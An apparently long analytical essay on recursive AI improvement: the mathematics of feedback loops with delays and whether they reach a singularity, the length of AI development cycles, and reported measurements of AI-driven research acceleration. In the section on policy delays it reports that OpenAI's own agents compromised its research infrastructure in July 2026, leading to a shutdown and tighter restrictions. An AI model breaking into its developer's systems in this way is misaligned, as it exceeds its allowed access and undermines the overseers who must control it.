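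The farm loop makes the same assumption about research effort as a fully automated software loop with a fixed number of chips. The difference between the farm gain of 0.28 and Chan and colleagues' AI gain of 1.39 therefore comes entirely from the estimated return to research. The two returns describe different kinds of technology, and the AI estimate is much less certain. But if both were correct, the farm loop would fade out even with a lag of six months, while the AI loop would amplify improvements by about 1.2 percent a year even with a lag of 28 years.

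## Whether a loop with delays can reach a singularity

A loop with a gain above 1 keeps amplifying improvements, but it does not necessarily have a singularity, a finite date at which the model's level of technology becomes infinite. The simplest equation that can produce one is

dA/dt = k · A^r

where k is a constant and r measures how strongly better technology speeds up progress. The growth equation for fully automated research has this form, with r = 1+λ−β. If r is 1, A grows exponentially and is finite at every date. If r is 2, and both k and the starting level are 1, the solution is A = 1/(1−t). Technology then reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and infinity at t = 1.

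A singularity occurs in finite time if r is even slightly above 1. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) wrote the exponent as (n+1)/n and found that the solution reaches infinity at t = n. An exponent of 1.01 therefore still gives a singularity, at t = 100.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The power law makes it look as though all growth faster than exponential must end in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. Let progress be any positive function of technology, dA/dt = f(A). Rising by a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

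t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

There is a singularity only if this total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition.

A becomes infinite in finite time only if the times taken by its successive doublings add up to a finite total. If f(A) = A, every doubling takes equally long, so the total is infinite. If f(A) = A², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total is finite. The case f(A) = A·log A falls between these. The logarithm rises by the same amount with each doubling, so the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n. The doublings keep getting shorter, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so A does not become infinite in finite time.

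Growth of this kind is still enormous. Moravec solved a similar equation, dx/dt = x·(1 + log x), starting from x = 1. The solution exceeds 5 at t = 1, then reaches almost 600 at t = 2 and about 190 million at t = 3. Squaring the factor in brackets brings back a singularity, at t = 1.

Ord suggests that total progress could be proportional to A·log A if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. But the formula would change if researchers duplicated slightly more work or ideas became slightly harder to find. Ord regards this in-between growth as a narrow possibility when feedback is continuous.

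### Loops that take time

Real loops are not continuous. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the sound has to cross the room before it can be amplified again, so the volume rises in steps. At a distance of 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. Steps in AI research can last months, and Ord models them directly:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Here Aₙ is the level of technology after n passes through the loop. With f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, the next levels are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. The differential equation with the same f has a singularity, but this sequence does not, because each pass adds a finite amount to a finite number.

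Whether the steps can ever add up to a singularity depends on how long they last. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth pass, and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Ord's theorem is that a singularity occurs if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many passes through the loop fit before any given date, and finitely many finite improvements cannot make technology infinite. If the improvements have a finite sum, technology stays below a ceiling however many passes there are. If the generation times have a finite sum but the improvements do not, infinitely many passes fit into a finite period and carry technology past every finite level.

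Ord uses two extreme loops to show that greatly exceeding one condition for a singularity cannot make up for failing the other. In the first loop, the nth pass takes 1/n of a unit of time and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. In the second, the nth pass takes 1/n^1.01 of a unit and adds only 1/n to A. The first loop has no singularity because the sum of 1/n is infinite, so its passes take infinite time in total. The second does have one, because the sum of 1/n^1.01 is finite and A still grows without limit.

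A loop without a singularity can be far ahead of a loop with one for almost the whole time before the singularity. Suppose that both loops start at A = 1 and that the first pass takes a month. Their timing is nearly the same, since a million passes take 14.4 months in the first loop and 13.5 in the second. The second loop reaches infinity after about 100.6 months, but after 99 months its technology has risen only to a little over 400. The first loop has no singularity, yet its technology exceeds a 620-digit number in just over two months.

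Ord also warns against confusing generation time, the length of one pass through the loop, with doubling time. Doubling time can shrink towards zero because each pass achieves more, even if the passes never get shorter, but only shrinking generation times can produce a singularity.

### A fixed delay, worked through

A delayed differential equation leads to the same conclusion. Take dx/dt = x², which goes from 1 to infinity between t = 0 and t = 1, and let progress depend on technology half a unit of time ago:

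dx/dt = x(t − 0.5)²

Suppose that x was 1 at all times up to t = 0. Until t = 0.5, the growth rate depends only on values of x from that period, so x rises at a constant rate of 1 and reaches 1.5. Over the next half unit, the rate climbs from 1 to 1.5² = 2.25, and x reaches 2.29. Repeating this calculation gives the later values in the table.

| Time | x with no delay | x with a delay of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
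| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | infinite | 2.29 |
| 1.5 | – | 4.02 |
| 2 | – | 8.74 |
| 2.5 | – | 27.3 |
| 3 | – | 164 |

No row can contain an infinite value. During each half unit, the growth rate depends only on values from the previous half unit, which are already fixed and finite. A finite rate acting for half a unit adds a finite amount, so the next half unit also starts from finite values. Mathematicians call this argument the method of steps, and *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) uses it to show that such equations have solutions for all time. Growth still speeds up, and x doubles more than twice in the single delay between t = 2.5 and t = 3.

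The argument needs a condition when today's technology also affects progress directly. In the standard growth equation, for example, a delay in putting better AI to work would apply to the AI workforce, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the current level of technology:

dA/dt = δ · (C · A(t−T))^λ · A(t)^(1−β)

During one delay period, the first factor involving A is already fixed. The second factor cannot reach infinity on its own if β is above zero, so there is still no singularity. If ideas became easier to find as technology improved, β would be negative and the second factor could produce a singularity despite the delay. *Delay-induced blow-up in a planar oscillation model* (2018) proves that a fixed delay can create a singularity in a system of equations that has none without it.

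### What the measured lag shapes allow

Measured lags are spread over time, so the result for a fixed delay applies to only some of them. Any lag with a strict gestation period still rules out a singularity. If research has no effect for two years, as in the trapezoidal lag usually assumed for farm research, then progress during any two-year period depends only on technology from before that period. The method of steps works as before, with steps of two years.

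A gamma lag with no gestation period is different. If its shape parameter is a whole number m, it is equivalent to a chain of m stages, each of which passes on a constant fraction of its contents per unit of time. In the notation of *Stability Analysis of A Single-Species Model with Distributed Delay* (2023), each stage follows

dxᵢ/dt = γ · (xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ)

and the average lag is m/γ. One stage gives an exponential lag. As the number of stages rises with the average held constant, the lag approaches a fixed delay, a limit that *Ross-Macdonald Models* (2020) uses for the waiting periods in malaria. But with any finite number of stages, a small part of the effect gets through the whole chain almost at once.

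That small part is enough for a singularity. Suppose that progress is a weighted average of what technology at each past date would have produced:

dx/dt = ∫ w(s) · x(t−s)² ds

Let W(h) be the share of the weight on lags shorter than h, and suppose that x has just reached some level X. Since x never falls, after a further time h at least a share W(h) of the weight rests on values of X or more. From then on, x grows at a rate of at least W(h)·X². After another h it has gained at least h·W(h)·X², and this gain amounts to a full doubling if

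h · W(h) = 1/X

So doubling from X takes at most 2h. With one stage, W(h) is roughly proportional to h when h is small, and h is then proportional to 1/√X. Each doubling of X therefore cuts the upper limit on the doubling time to about 71 percent of its previous value. With m stages, W(h) is roughly proportional to hᵐ and the limit shrinks more slowly. With ten stages, for example, each doubling cuts it to 94 percent of its previous value. In both cases the limits form a geometric series with a finite sum, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

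The proof fails for a strict gestation lag because W(h) is zero until h exceeds that lag, so h cannot fall below the lag however large X becomes. With the gamma lag, the quickest responses matter more as growth speeds up, which effectively shortens the loop's generation time.

In the table's example, an exponential lag averaging 0.5 gives x = 2.73 at t = 1 and about 42 at t = 2, and x becomes infinite at about t = 2.28. A single lag of 0.5 prevents the singularity, but spreading the same average delay over many lags only postpones it. *Blow-up collocation solutions of nonlinear homogeneous Volterra integral equations* (Benítez and Bolós, 2011) reports a similar postponement in numerical results. The solution to its equation, which also squares large values, becomes infinite at t = 3 with no lag and at about t = 5.78 when the effect of each past value builds up from zero.

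Volterra equations, in which a quantity depends on an integral over its own past, have a general theory that confirms the result. Many of them come from models of combustion, where infinity represents an explosion. Mydlarczyk (2017), in *A system of Volterra integral equations with blowing up solutions*, gives an exact test for weights that follow a power of the lag. Appleby and Patterson (2017), in *Blow-up and superexponential growth in superlinear Volterra equations*, cite a theorem by Hermann Brunner and Zhanwen Yang that needs the power law only near zero, so it also covers gamma lags. For a loop with m stages, the central condition is that

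∫ (u/f(u))^(1/(m+1)) · du/u

is finite when the integral runs to infinity. With no stages, this is Ord's blow-up condition. For f(u) = u^r, the integral is finite for every r above 1, whatever the number of stages.

*Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida 2026) proves a matching result for a loop that averages past technology first and then raises the average to a power. With an exponential lag, every power above 1 leads to a singularity, no matter how slowly the lag fades. The lag also makes technology rise more steeply just before the singularity at time T. If the power is 2, technology rises like 1/(T−t)³, compared with 1/(T−t) without a lag. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida 2026) uses a lower bound on the singularity's date to show that such a lag cannot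 make the singularity happen earlier, provided the lag's weights add up to 1 and past technology was no better than today's.

Lags do remove the singularity from loops close to the border. For f(A) = A·(log A)^q with no lag, any q above 1 gives a singularity, but with m exponential stages, the integral test requires q above m+1. A single stage therefore removes the singularity from A·(log A)², and with ten stages q would have to be above 11. This supports Ord's view that growth faster than exponential but never infinite becomes much more common once the loop takes time, although for power laws only a true minimum delay produces such growth.

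A singularity can be ruled out even without a strict gestation lag. *Blow-up conditions for nonlinear Volterra integral equations with power nonlinearity* (2008) gives a test based on how quickly the cumulative weight rises from zero. For example, a cumulative weight that starts like e^(−e^(1/s)) is positive at every lag s > 0, but it rises too slowly at first to allow a singularity. The gamma curves rise much faster at short lags.

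Farm data cannot show whether a loop with delays can reach a singularity. The lag curve that Alston and colleagues preferred for American states corresponds to ten stages averaging 2.8 years each. In a continuous version of that curve, less than one hundred-billionth of the effect arrives in the first year. Replacing that share with zero would not change any estimate of the return to research, but it would make a singularity impossible. The smooth curve is only a convenient approximation, since breeders cannot develop and distribute a new wheat variety within hours. If every route through a real loop takes at least some minimum time, the fixed-delay result applies, even if that minimum is far shorter than the average lag.

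### Shrinking generation times

A loop with a minimum delay could still have a singularity if the minimum kept shrinking. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described an early model of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, he reasoned, the work would go twice as fast and the cost would halve every two years.

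Ord retells the model in discrete steps. If computing speed doubles in two years and the researchers run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The generation times 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … add up to four years. Solomonoff's own equations are continuous:

dc/dt = R · x
d(ln x)/dt = a · c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including machines, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Both c and x start at 1, and a is set so that x doubles every four years if the community stays the same size. If a year's spending at the initial price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, c becomes infinite after four to five years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes about 11 years. With a hundredth, it takes a little over 21 years, less than five times as long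 as with the full amount.

Solomonoff did not expect an actual infinity. He wrote that infinities usually mean the equations have broken down, and he saw the continued fall in computing costs as the critical assumption. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

Moravec looked for the weakest assumption that would still give a singularity. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 1999), computers create knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power. Growth is only exponential if that power is proportional to knowledge, but there is a singularity if it is proportional to the square of knowledge, because better knowledge yields both faster computers and more of them. In terms of generation times, the loop reaches a singularity if the nth pass through it takes time proportional to 1/n², but not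 if it takes time proportional to 1/n.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Each loop may get much faster but still have a minimum time. An AI agent can already rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes AI research productive, and the gains would probably run out unless the model improved too. By contrast, designing a successor to the most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades.

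With such a floor, Ord expects growth to go through several phases. At first, human research produces steady exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate rises. Once generation times reach the floor, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, technology approaches some upper limit and growth slows down.

Suppose that each pass improves technology by 20 percent, the first pass takes 12 months, and each later pass is 10 percent shorter. If there is no minimum length for a pass, infinitely many passes fit into 120 months, so there is a singularity after ten years. If a pass must take at least one month, technology follows the same path for the first 24 passes, which take about 110 months and improve it 80-fold. After that, it improves by 20 percent a month, or almost ninefold a year. At ten years, when the singularity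 would have occurred without the minimum, technology is about 410 times its original level.

Growth returns to exponential only if each pass brings the same percentage improvement. If better technology also made each pass more productive, growth would keep accelerating after generation times reached their minimum, as it does in the fixed-delay example, but there would still be no singularity.

### How much the distinction matters

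Someone worried about rapid AI progress can reply that these arguments are not reassuring, because progress could still be very fast without a singularity. In the illustration with a one-month floor, a forecaster who wrongly expected a singularity would still have predicted the first nine years exactly. Ord accepts much of this reply. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, a decade of progress would arrive every year, bringing many of the same dangers as a singularity.

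Reaching infinity also means less than it seems to, because it depends on the measure. If a system stops making mistakes on one kind of task, its error rate there falls to zero and the average time between its failures becomes infinite, even though nothing else about it has changed. Ord makes a similar point about time horizons, which measure AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the tasks in the test, but it might still lack creativity or learn slowly.

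Early data cannot be used to tell whether a singularity lies ahead. If monthly growth rises from 10 to 20 to 30 percent, a power law with an exponent above 1 may seem to fit, but so does the curve e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. The blow-up condition concerns all levels of technology up to infinity, but a forecaster can observe only a small range of them.

The length of the delay starts to matter much sooner than whether a singularity exists. In the fixed-delay example, x is a quarter lower at t = 0.5 than it would be without a delay, and by t = 1 the equation without a delay no longer gives usable answers. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

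## How long one cycle of AI development takes

The length of one cycle of an AI feedback loop depends on how an improvement reaches AI researchers. A faster way of running an existing model can help them the day it first works. A change in how models learn may not help until the next large training run, and a better chip can't help until a factory makes it. Outsiders see little of this process. Some leading companies now publish figures on their own research, but Chan and colleagues describe the reporting as incomplete and uneven.

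### From an idea to a working model

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the work needed to get an improvement into one of the company's core models. Researchers design the change, write tests to judge whether it helps, and build the software to try it at a larger scale. They watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and they put successful changes into a core training run. A failure at any point can hold up everything else.

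Most computing power goes into this work, not the final run. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates that final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development. The figures for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. A company can run many small experiments at once, so the time an idea spends at this stage depends mainly on how many rounds of testing it needs and how large the tests must be. Chan and colleagues consider the required size an open question. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, but small tests may reveal little about what works in the biggest models.

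The large training run, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data, is probably the longest single wait and can take three months or more. Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models had grown about 40% a year since 2020. It also argued that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expected the leading developers to reach that limit around 2027.

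A simple calculation shows why there is a limit. Suppose that a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and that a training run must use the methods available on the day it starts. A longer run does more training, but with older methods. If methods improve at a continuous rate g, the value of a run of length T is proportional to

T · e^(−gT)

The best length for a training run is T = 1/g, where g is the growth rate of software efficiency. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as in the example from Chan and colleagues, g is about 0.154 a month and the best length is 6.5 months. If software progress became ten times faster, the best length would fall to about 20 days. Faster progress therefore gives companies a reason to shorten their training runs, which would shorten the loop's generation time.

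Reinforcement learning follows the large run. The model attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever succeeded. Developers can repeat this stage on the same model, so they can apply improvements to the stage without waiting for another large run. One recent model gives a rough idea of the timing. OpenAI was running reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models in late July 2026, and it published the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document on the model's abilities and risks, in September. The gap of several weeks may not be typical, because OpenAI was rebuilding its security at the same time.

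One cycle of the feedback loop ends when the company's own researchers start using the new model, which can be well before customers get it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up rose from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold once it included recent internal models.

### Why release dates mislead

Developers now release new models more often than the length of a large training run would seem to allow. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted flagship releases by seven leading developers and found 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. The average developer went from one release every seven months to one every eight weeks.

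Developers can release models this often if they train several at once, or if many releases are improved versions of an existing model. The interval between releases can therefore be much shorter than the time it takes to make a model.

Suppose a developer starts a 13-week training run every eight weeks. The second run begins five weeks before the first ends, so the first model cannot help design a run until the third, which starts in week 16. The generation time for design improvements is then 16 weeks, twice the interval between releases. The first model could still find bugs in the second run or help with its reinforcement learning, and those improvements would take effect sooner.

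Release counts also depend on what qualifies as a new model. In March 2025, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* put the gap between frontier models at one to two years. Segreto's figures for 2025 imply a gap of about three and a half months.

### Software, chip design and chip production

AI can also improve the hardware it runs on. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops and gives a rough chance that each, on its own, would make progress accelerate. These estimates assume that AI does all the work in the loop and that people do nothing to slow it down.

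| Loop | What AI improves | Main wait before AI researchers benefit | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and ways of running models | Testing, and sometimes a new training run | 50% |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing methods | Making and installing the new chips | 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Building factories, data centres and power supplies | 80% |

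So the loop most likely to accelerate is also the slowest. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. A new chip design can avoid most of that wait if existing factories can make it. Data centres can be built faster than chip factories. In 2024 the AI company xAI said that it had built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, inside an existing factory building in Memphis.

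Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to a project's lead time. When Epoch AI made the estimate, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power, and that stock of computing power was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this until around 2035.

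Yet the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This growth does not make the hardware loops fast, because chips sold in 2026 come largely from designs and factories that companies started years earlier, when AI could contribute much less.

Davidson and colleagues add up the strengths of the loops to judge whether progress as a whole would accelerate. They put the chance at about 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and about 90 percent for all three loops. The effect of combining loops also depends on their lags. Suppose that the software loop has a gain of 0.8 and a lag of six months, and that the hardware loops together have a gain of 0.5 and a lag of five years. Each would fade out alone. Together they have a gain of 1.3, but a lead in technology grows by only about 15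 percent a year, because that growth depends on hardware returns that take five years to arrive. If the software loop had a gain of 1.2 instead, the lead would grow by 44 percent a year without the hardware loops and 59 percent with them.

### Retraining from scratch

One objection to forecasts of a very fast software loop is that training runs take a long time. However good the AI researchers become, they may have to wait three months to see their ideas in a new model. Forethought, a research organization, examined this objection in two ways in a note it presents as rough and tentative.

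The first analysis is based on how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles. Forethought's middle estimate is about five if new methods take effect at once. If models must be retrained to use new methods, training runs must also take half as long for the overall pace to double. Developers can use one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of training a better one. The pace then doubles after six doublings of software efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

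By the same reasoning, if the pace would double after N doublings without retraining, it doubles after N + 1 with retraining. Retraining therefore matters most in the most extreme scenarios, where N is smallest. With N = 1, acceleration takes twice as long.

This analysis assumes that research and training happen one at a time. They actually overlap, which should reduce the delay. But the analysis also assumes that developers can always shorten a training run by spreading the work over more chips. If they cannot, because some training steps must happen in sequence, Forethought accepts that retraining could slow progress much more.

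The second analysis is a numerical model of what happens after AI takes over all the research. It starts with software progress about ten times faster than in 2025 and an AI model that took 100 days to train. In one version, better methods immediately make the AIs doing the research more productive. In the other, half the computing power goes to finding better methods and half to further training, and the AIs improve only as the training accumulates. The table shows how many months each version takes to reach infinite software progress, though in reality some other limit would be reached first.

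| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run took 100 days | Retraining, first run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the process take about three times as long if the first training run took 100 days, and about twice as long if that run took 30 days. The first analysis gave a much smaller delay because it let training runs shrink gradually as progress sped up, so they would already be short by the time progress was ten times faster. In the numerical model, by contrast, full automation arrives while runs still take months.

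The more pessimistic assumption fits past trends better, because training runs were getting longer. Cutting a run from 100 days to 30 through efficiency alone would take about 1.7 doublings of training efficiency. At one doubling every 4.5 months, a developer would use up almost eight months of efficiency gains that could have gone into a more capable model. More chips could also shorten the run, if the training can use them.

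In the numerical model, the developer keeps all earlier training and adds to it each day. Waits would be longer if each new AI model were trained from scratch. The numerical model still has a singularity only because it sets no minimum training time.

Some improvements don't require retraining a model. Forethought left two kinds out of its analysis, better ways of running a finished model and improvements that developers add after the main training, but it thinks these might permit very fast progress. A separate Forethought analysis, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argues that efficiency gains have made experiments and training runs cheaper in the past and could keep making them faster. It is unclear how far a developer can improve a model before having to train a new one.

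### Which stages AI now does

AI already does much of the work between training runs. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. That month, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for each workday of human labour.

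OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they did more of everything, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of their output, and people still chose the research priorities and decided which systems to scale up.

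OpenAI published a second set of measurements in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company grouped tasks by how long they would take a person and estimated how often agents completed them without human help.

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| 2–4 hours of human work | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
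| 4–8 hours of human work | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to mid-October |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25%, August to mid-October |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise does not measure ability alone. If researchers now delegate harder tasks, the figures understate the improvement.

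Differences between tasks affect generation time more than the averages do. An agent that monitors a training run well can catch a fault at night and prevent days of wasted computing, but it does not make a successful run shorter. If agents cannot finish the code for serving a new model, people have to do part of the work between training and internal use. Relying on human attention also causes delay. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. If a project needed five tasks in a row, each with an independent 46 percent chance of success, agents would complete it unaided only about 2 percent of the time.

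### How much faster progress has become

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed outside estimate of the overall effect. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, interviewing staff and examining internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

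The public evidence comes from an index that combines many test scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it.

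Anthropic left most of the evidence that METR found most informative out of the public version of the report, including details of bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress. The public version also has no separate figures for the stages of training, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic completes each cycle in half the time or makes twice as much progress in a cycle of the same length. Either would double the pace, but only the first would shorten the generation time.

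Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers' work must have sped up far more than twofold. A model's capabilities depend on both its training compute and its algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Progress in algorithms depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that two- to threefold increase, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's estimate, which is very uncertain, is a tenfold speed-up today. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

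Giving labour and experiments equal weight is a convenient assumption, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity. But if Cotra is roughly right, most of the time that AI saves researchers does not shorten the time needed to develop a better model. Cotra attributes this difference to limited computing power and does not include delays in the calculation. Fixed waiting times for experiments and training would produce much the same pattern, so the overall pace is not enough to distinguish the two causes. METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that it soon might.

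### Delays set by policy

Companies and governments impose some waits deliberately. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On July 20 it shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

More restrictions followed on August 7, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent over the next week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. A restriction on one model can therefore delay that model while most of the company's research continues. It slows the feedback loop less if work on the other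 models is nearly as useful.

A single two-week pause postpones later progress by at most about two weeks, but a two-week review before every new model goes into internal use lengthens every cycle. If a cycle takes 90 days and the gain per cycle stays the same, the review extends it to 104 days and lowers the loop's growth rate by 13 percent. If the cycle has shrunk to 30 days, the same review lowers the growth rate by 32 percent. A safety check of fixed length therefore slows the loop by a larger percentage as development speeds up, which increases the pressure to shorten the check.

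Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider outside evaluations before companies use new systems internally, and limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Such limits would directly restrict the loop's speed, because a developer that had reached the limit would gain nothing from shortening its training runs.

### How quickly models and methods lose their value

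A leading model loses its commercial advantage within months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by four months on average. In hacking ability, the gap was six to seven months. The price of a given level of performance also falls quickly. One study cited by Chan and colleagues found that it dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Even a ninefold drop is a loss of 89 percent in a year, whereas Li and Hall estimated that the profit from software research declines by about 31 percent a year. The first figure measures price and the second measures profit, and cheaper hardware explains part of the fall in price, but both describe losses to a technology's owner.

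The methods behind a model can remain useful long after the model is obsolete. The transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, has outlasted many generations of models. Chan and colleagues note that it brings large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones with little. Its value to research therefore grew as training runs got bigger. Models can also leave behind resources for training their successors, such as data and practice environments.

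Other methods probably stop being useful quickly. A fix for one model's weakness no longer helps once its successor doesn't have that weakness, and a trick that helps small models may do nothing for large ones. An average across all AI research would have to include these minor results along with the transformer.

The difference could determine whether the loop amplifies improvements. Suppose a 1 percent lead creates new leads at a rate of 1 percent a year for as long as it lasts. If leads last four months on average, as the gap between closed and open models might suggest, the loop gain is one third and the loop fades out. If they last three years, the gain is 3 and the loop grows. The four-month figure is wrong for this purpose because it reflects private depreciation.

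Published figures on prices, release dates and competitors' progress don't measure how long a method stays useful to researchers. A developer could measure this by training a current model without one older method and recording how much more computing power the model needs to perform equally well. Repeating the test on each new generation of models would show how the method's value changes with age. The tests would take a lot of computing power, and results from small models might not hold for the largest ones.

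## How far AI can shorten research lags

Economists and health researchers measured research lags when people did all the research. AI can now do some of that work much faster, but part of every lag passes while nobody is doing research. Crops have to grow, patients have to take a drug long enough to show whether it works, and farmers have to decide that a new seed is worth buying. The table divides a research lag into parts according to what determines how long each one takes.

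| Part of the lag | What sets its length | How AI could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and writing | How fast researchers read, reason and write | Doing the work itself |
| Experiments that can run side by side | Money, equipment and computing power | Choosing better experiments and running more at once |
| Steps that must follow one another | The number of steps and the time each takes | Finding a route with fewer steps, or building faster tools |
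| Biological time | Growing seasons and the course of a disease | Predicting some results in advance |
| Approval | The evidence regulators want, and their workload | Preparing and checking applications |
| Adoption | Users' money, training and equipment | Adapting products to local needs and teaching people to use them |

Only the time spent on thinking and writing shrinks in direct proportion to the speed of AI. If a 17-year lag, the best-known figure for health research, included 5 years of work that AI could do ten times as fast, those 5 years would become 6 months. The other 12 years would stay the same, so the lag would be 12.5 years. If AI did its part instantly, the lag would be 12 years.

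Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies a general formula for this, Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the total time that AI can shorten, and S is how many times faster AI makes that part. If AI makes 5 years of a 17-year lag 10 times faster (f = 5/17, S = 10), the whole process runs only 1.36 times as fast. To halve the 17-year lag, AI would have to speed up stages that together take more than 8.5 years, no matter how much faster it made them.

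Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic. The formula assumes that stages follow one another and that faster work at one stage leaves the others unchanged. If a company builds a factory during a long clinical trial, building it faster saves no time. But an AI system that predicts which patients will respond to a drug might allow a smaller, quicker trial. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) also includes bottlenecks among the three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field, along with the share of research tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them.

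### Research on computers

Software has fewer physical bottlenecks than most fields. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that testing a drug or a chip requires physical processes, while almost every stage of software development happens on a computer. AI can therefore repeat the whole cycle thousands of times without waiting for a laboratory or factory.

*SplatLab* (2026) describes an AI system that does research on 3D Gaussian splatting, a way of building three-dimensional scenes from images. The system reads earlier papers, reproduces their results, tries to improve on them and writes up what it finds. It does in days what takes a graduate student months. The pace of discovery then depends on the number and speed of chips instead of the researcher's time.

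Waiting for computers can take up most of a research project. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an AI agent spent several weeks on a problem in model design, and about 90 percent of that time went to queueing for computers or training models. Even an agent that thought instantly would have finished only about 10 percent sooner. More chips would have shortened the queue, but not necessarily the training.

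### Dividing research among AI workers

Full automation could greatly expand the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models. These AI workers would speed up research only to the extent that they could do different useful work in parallel.

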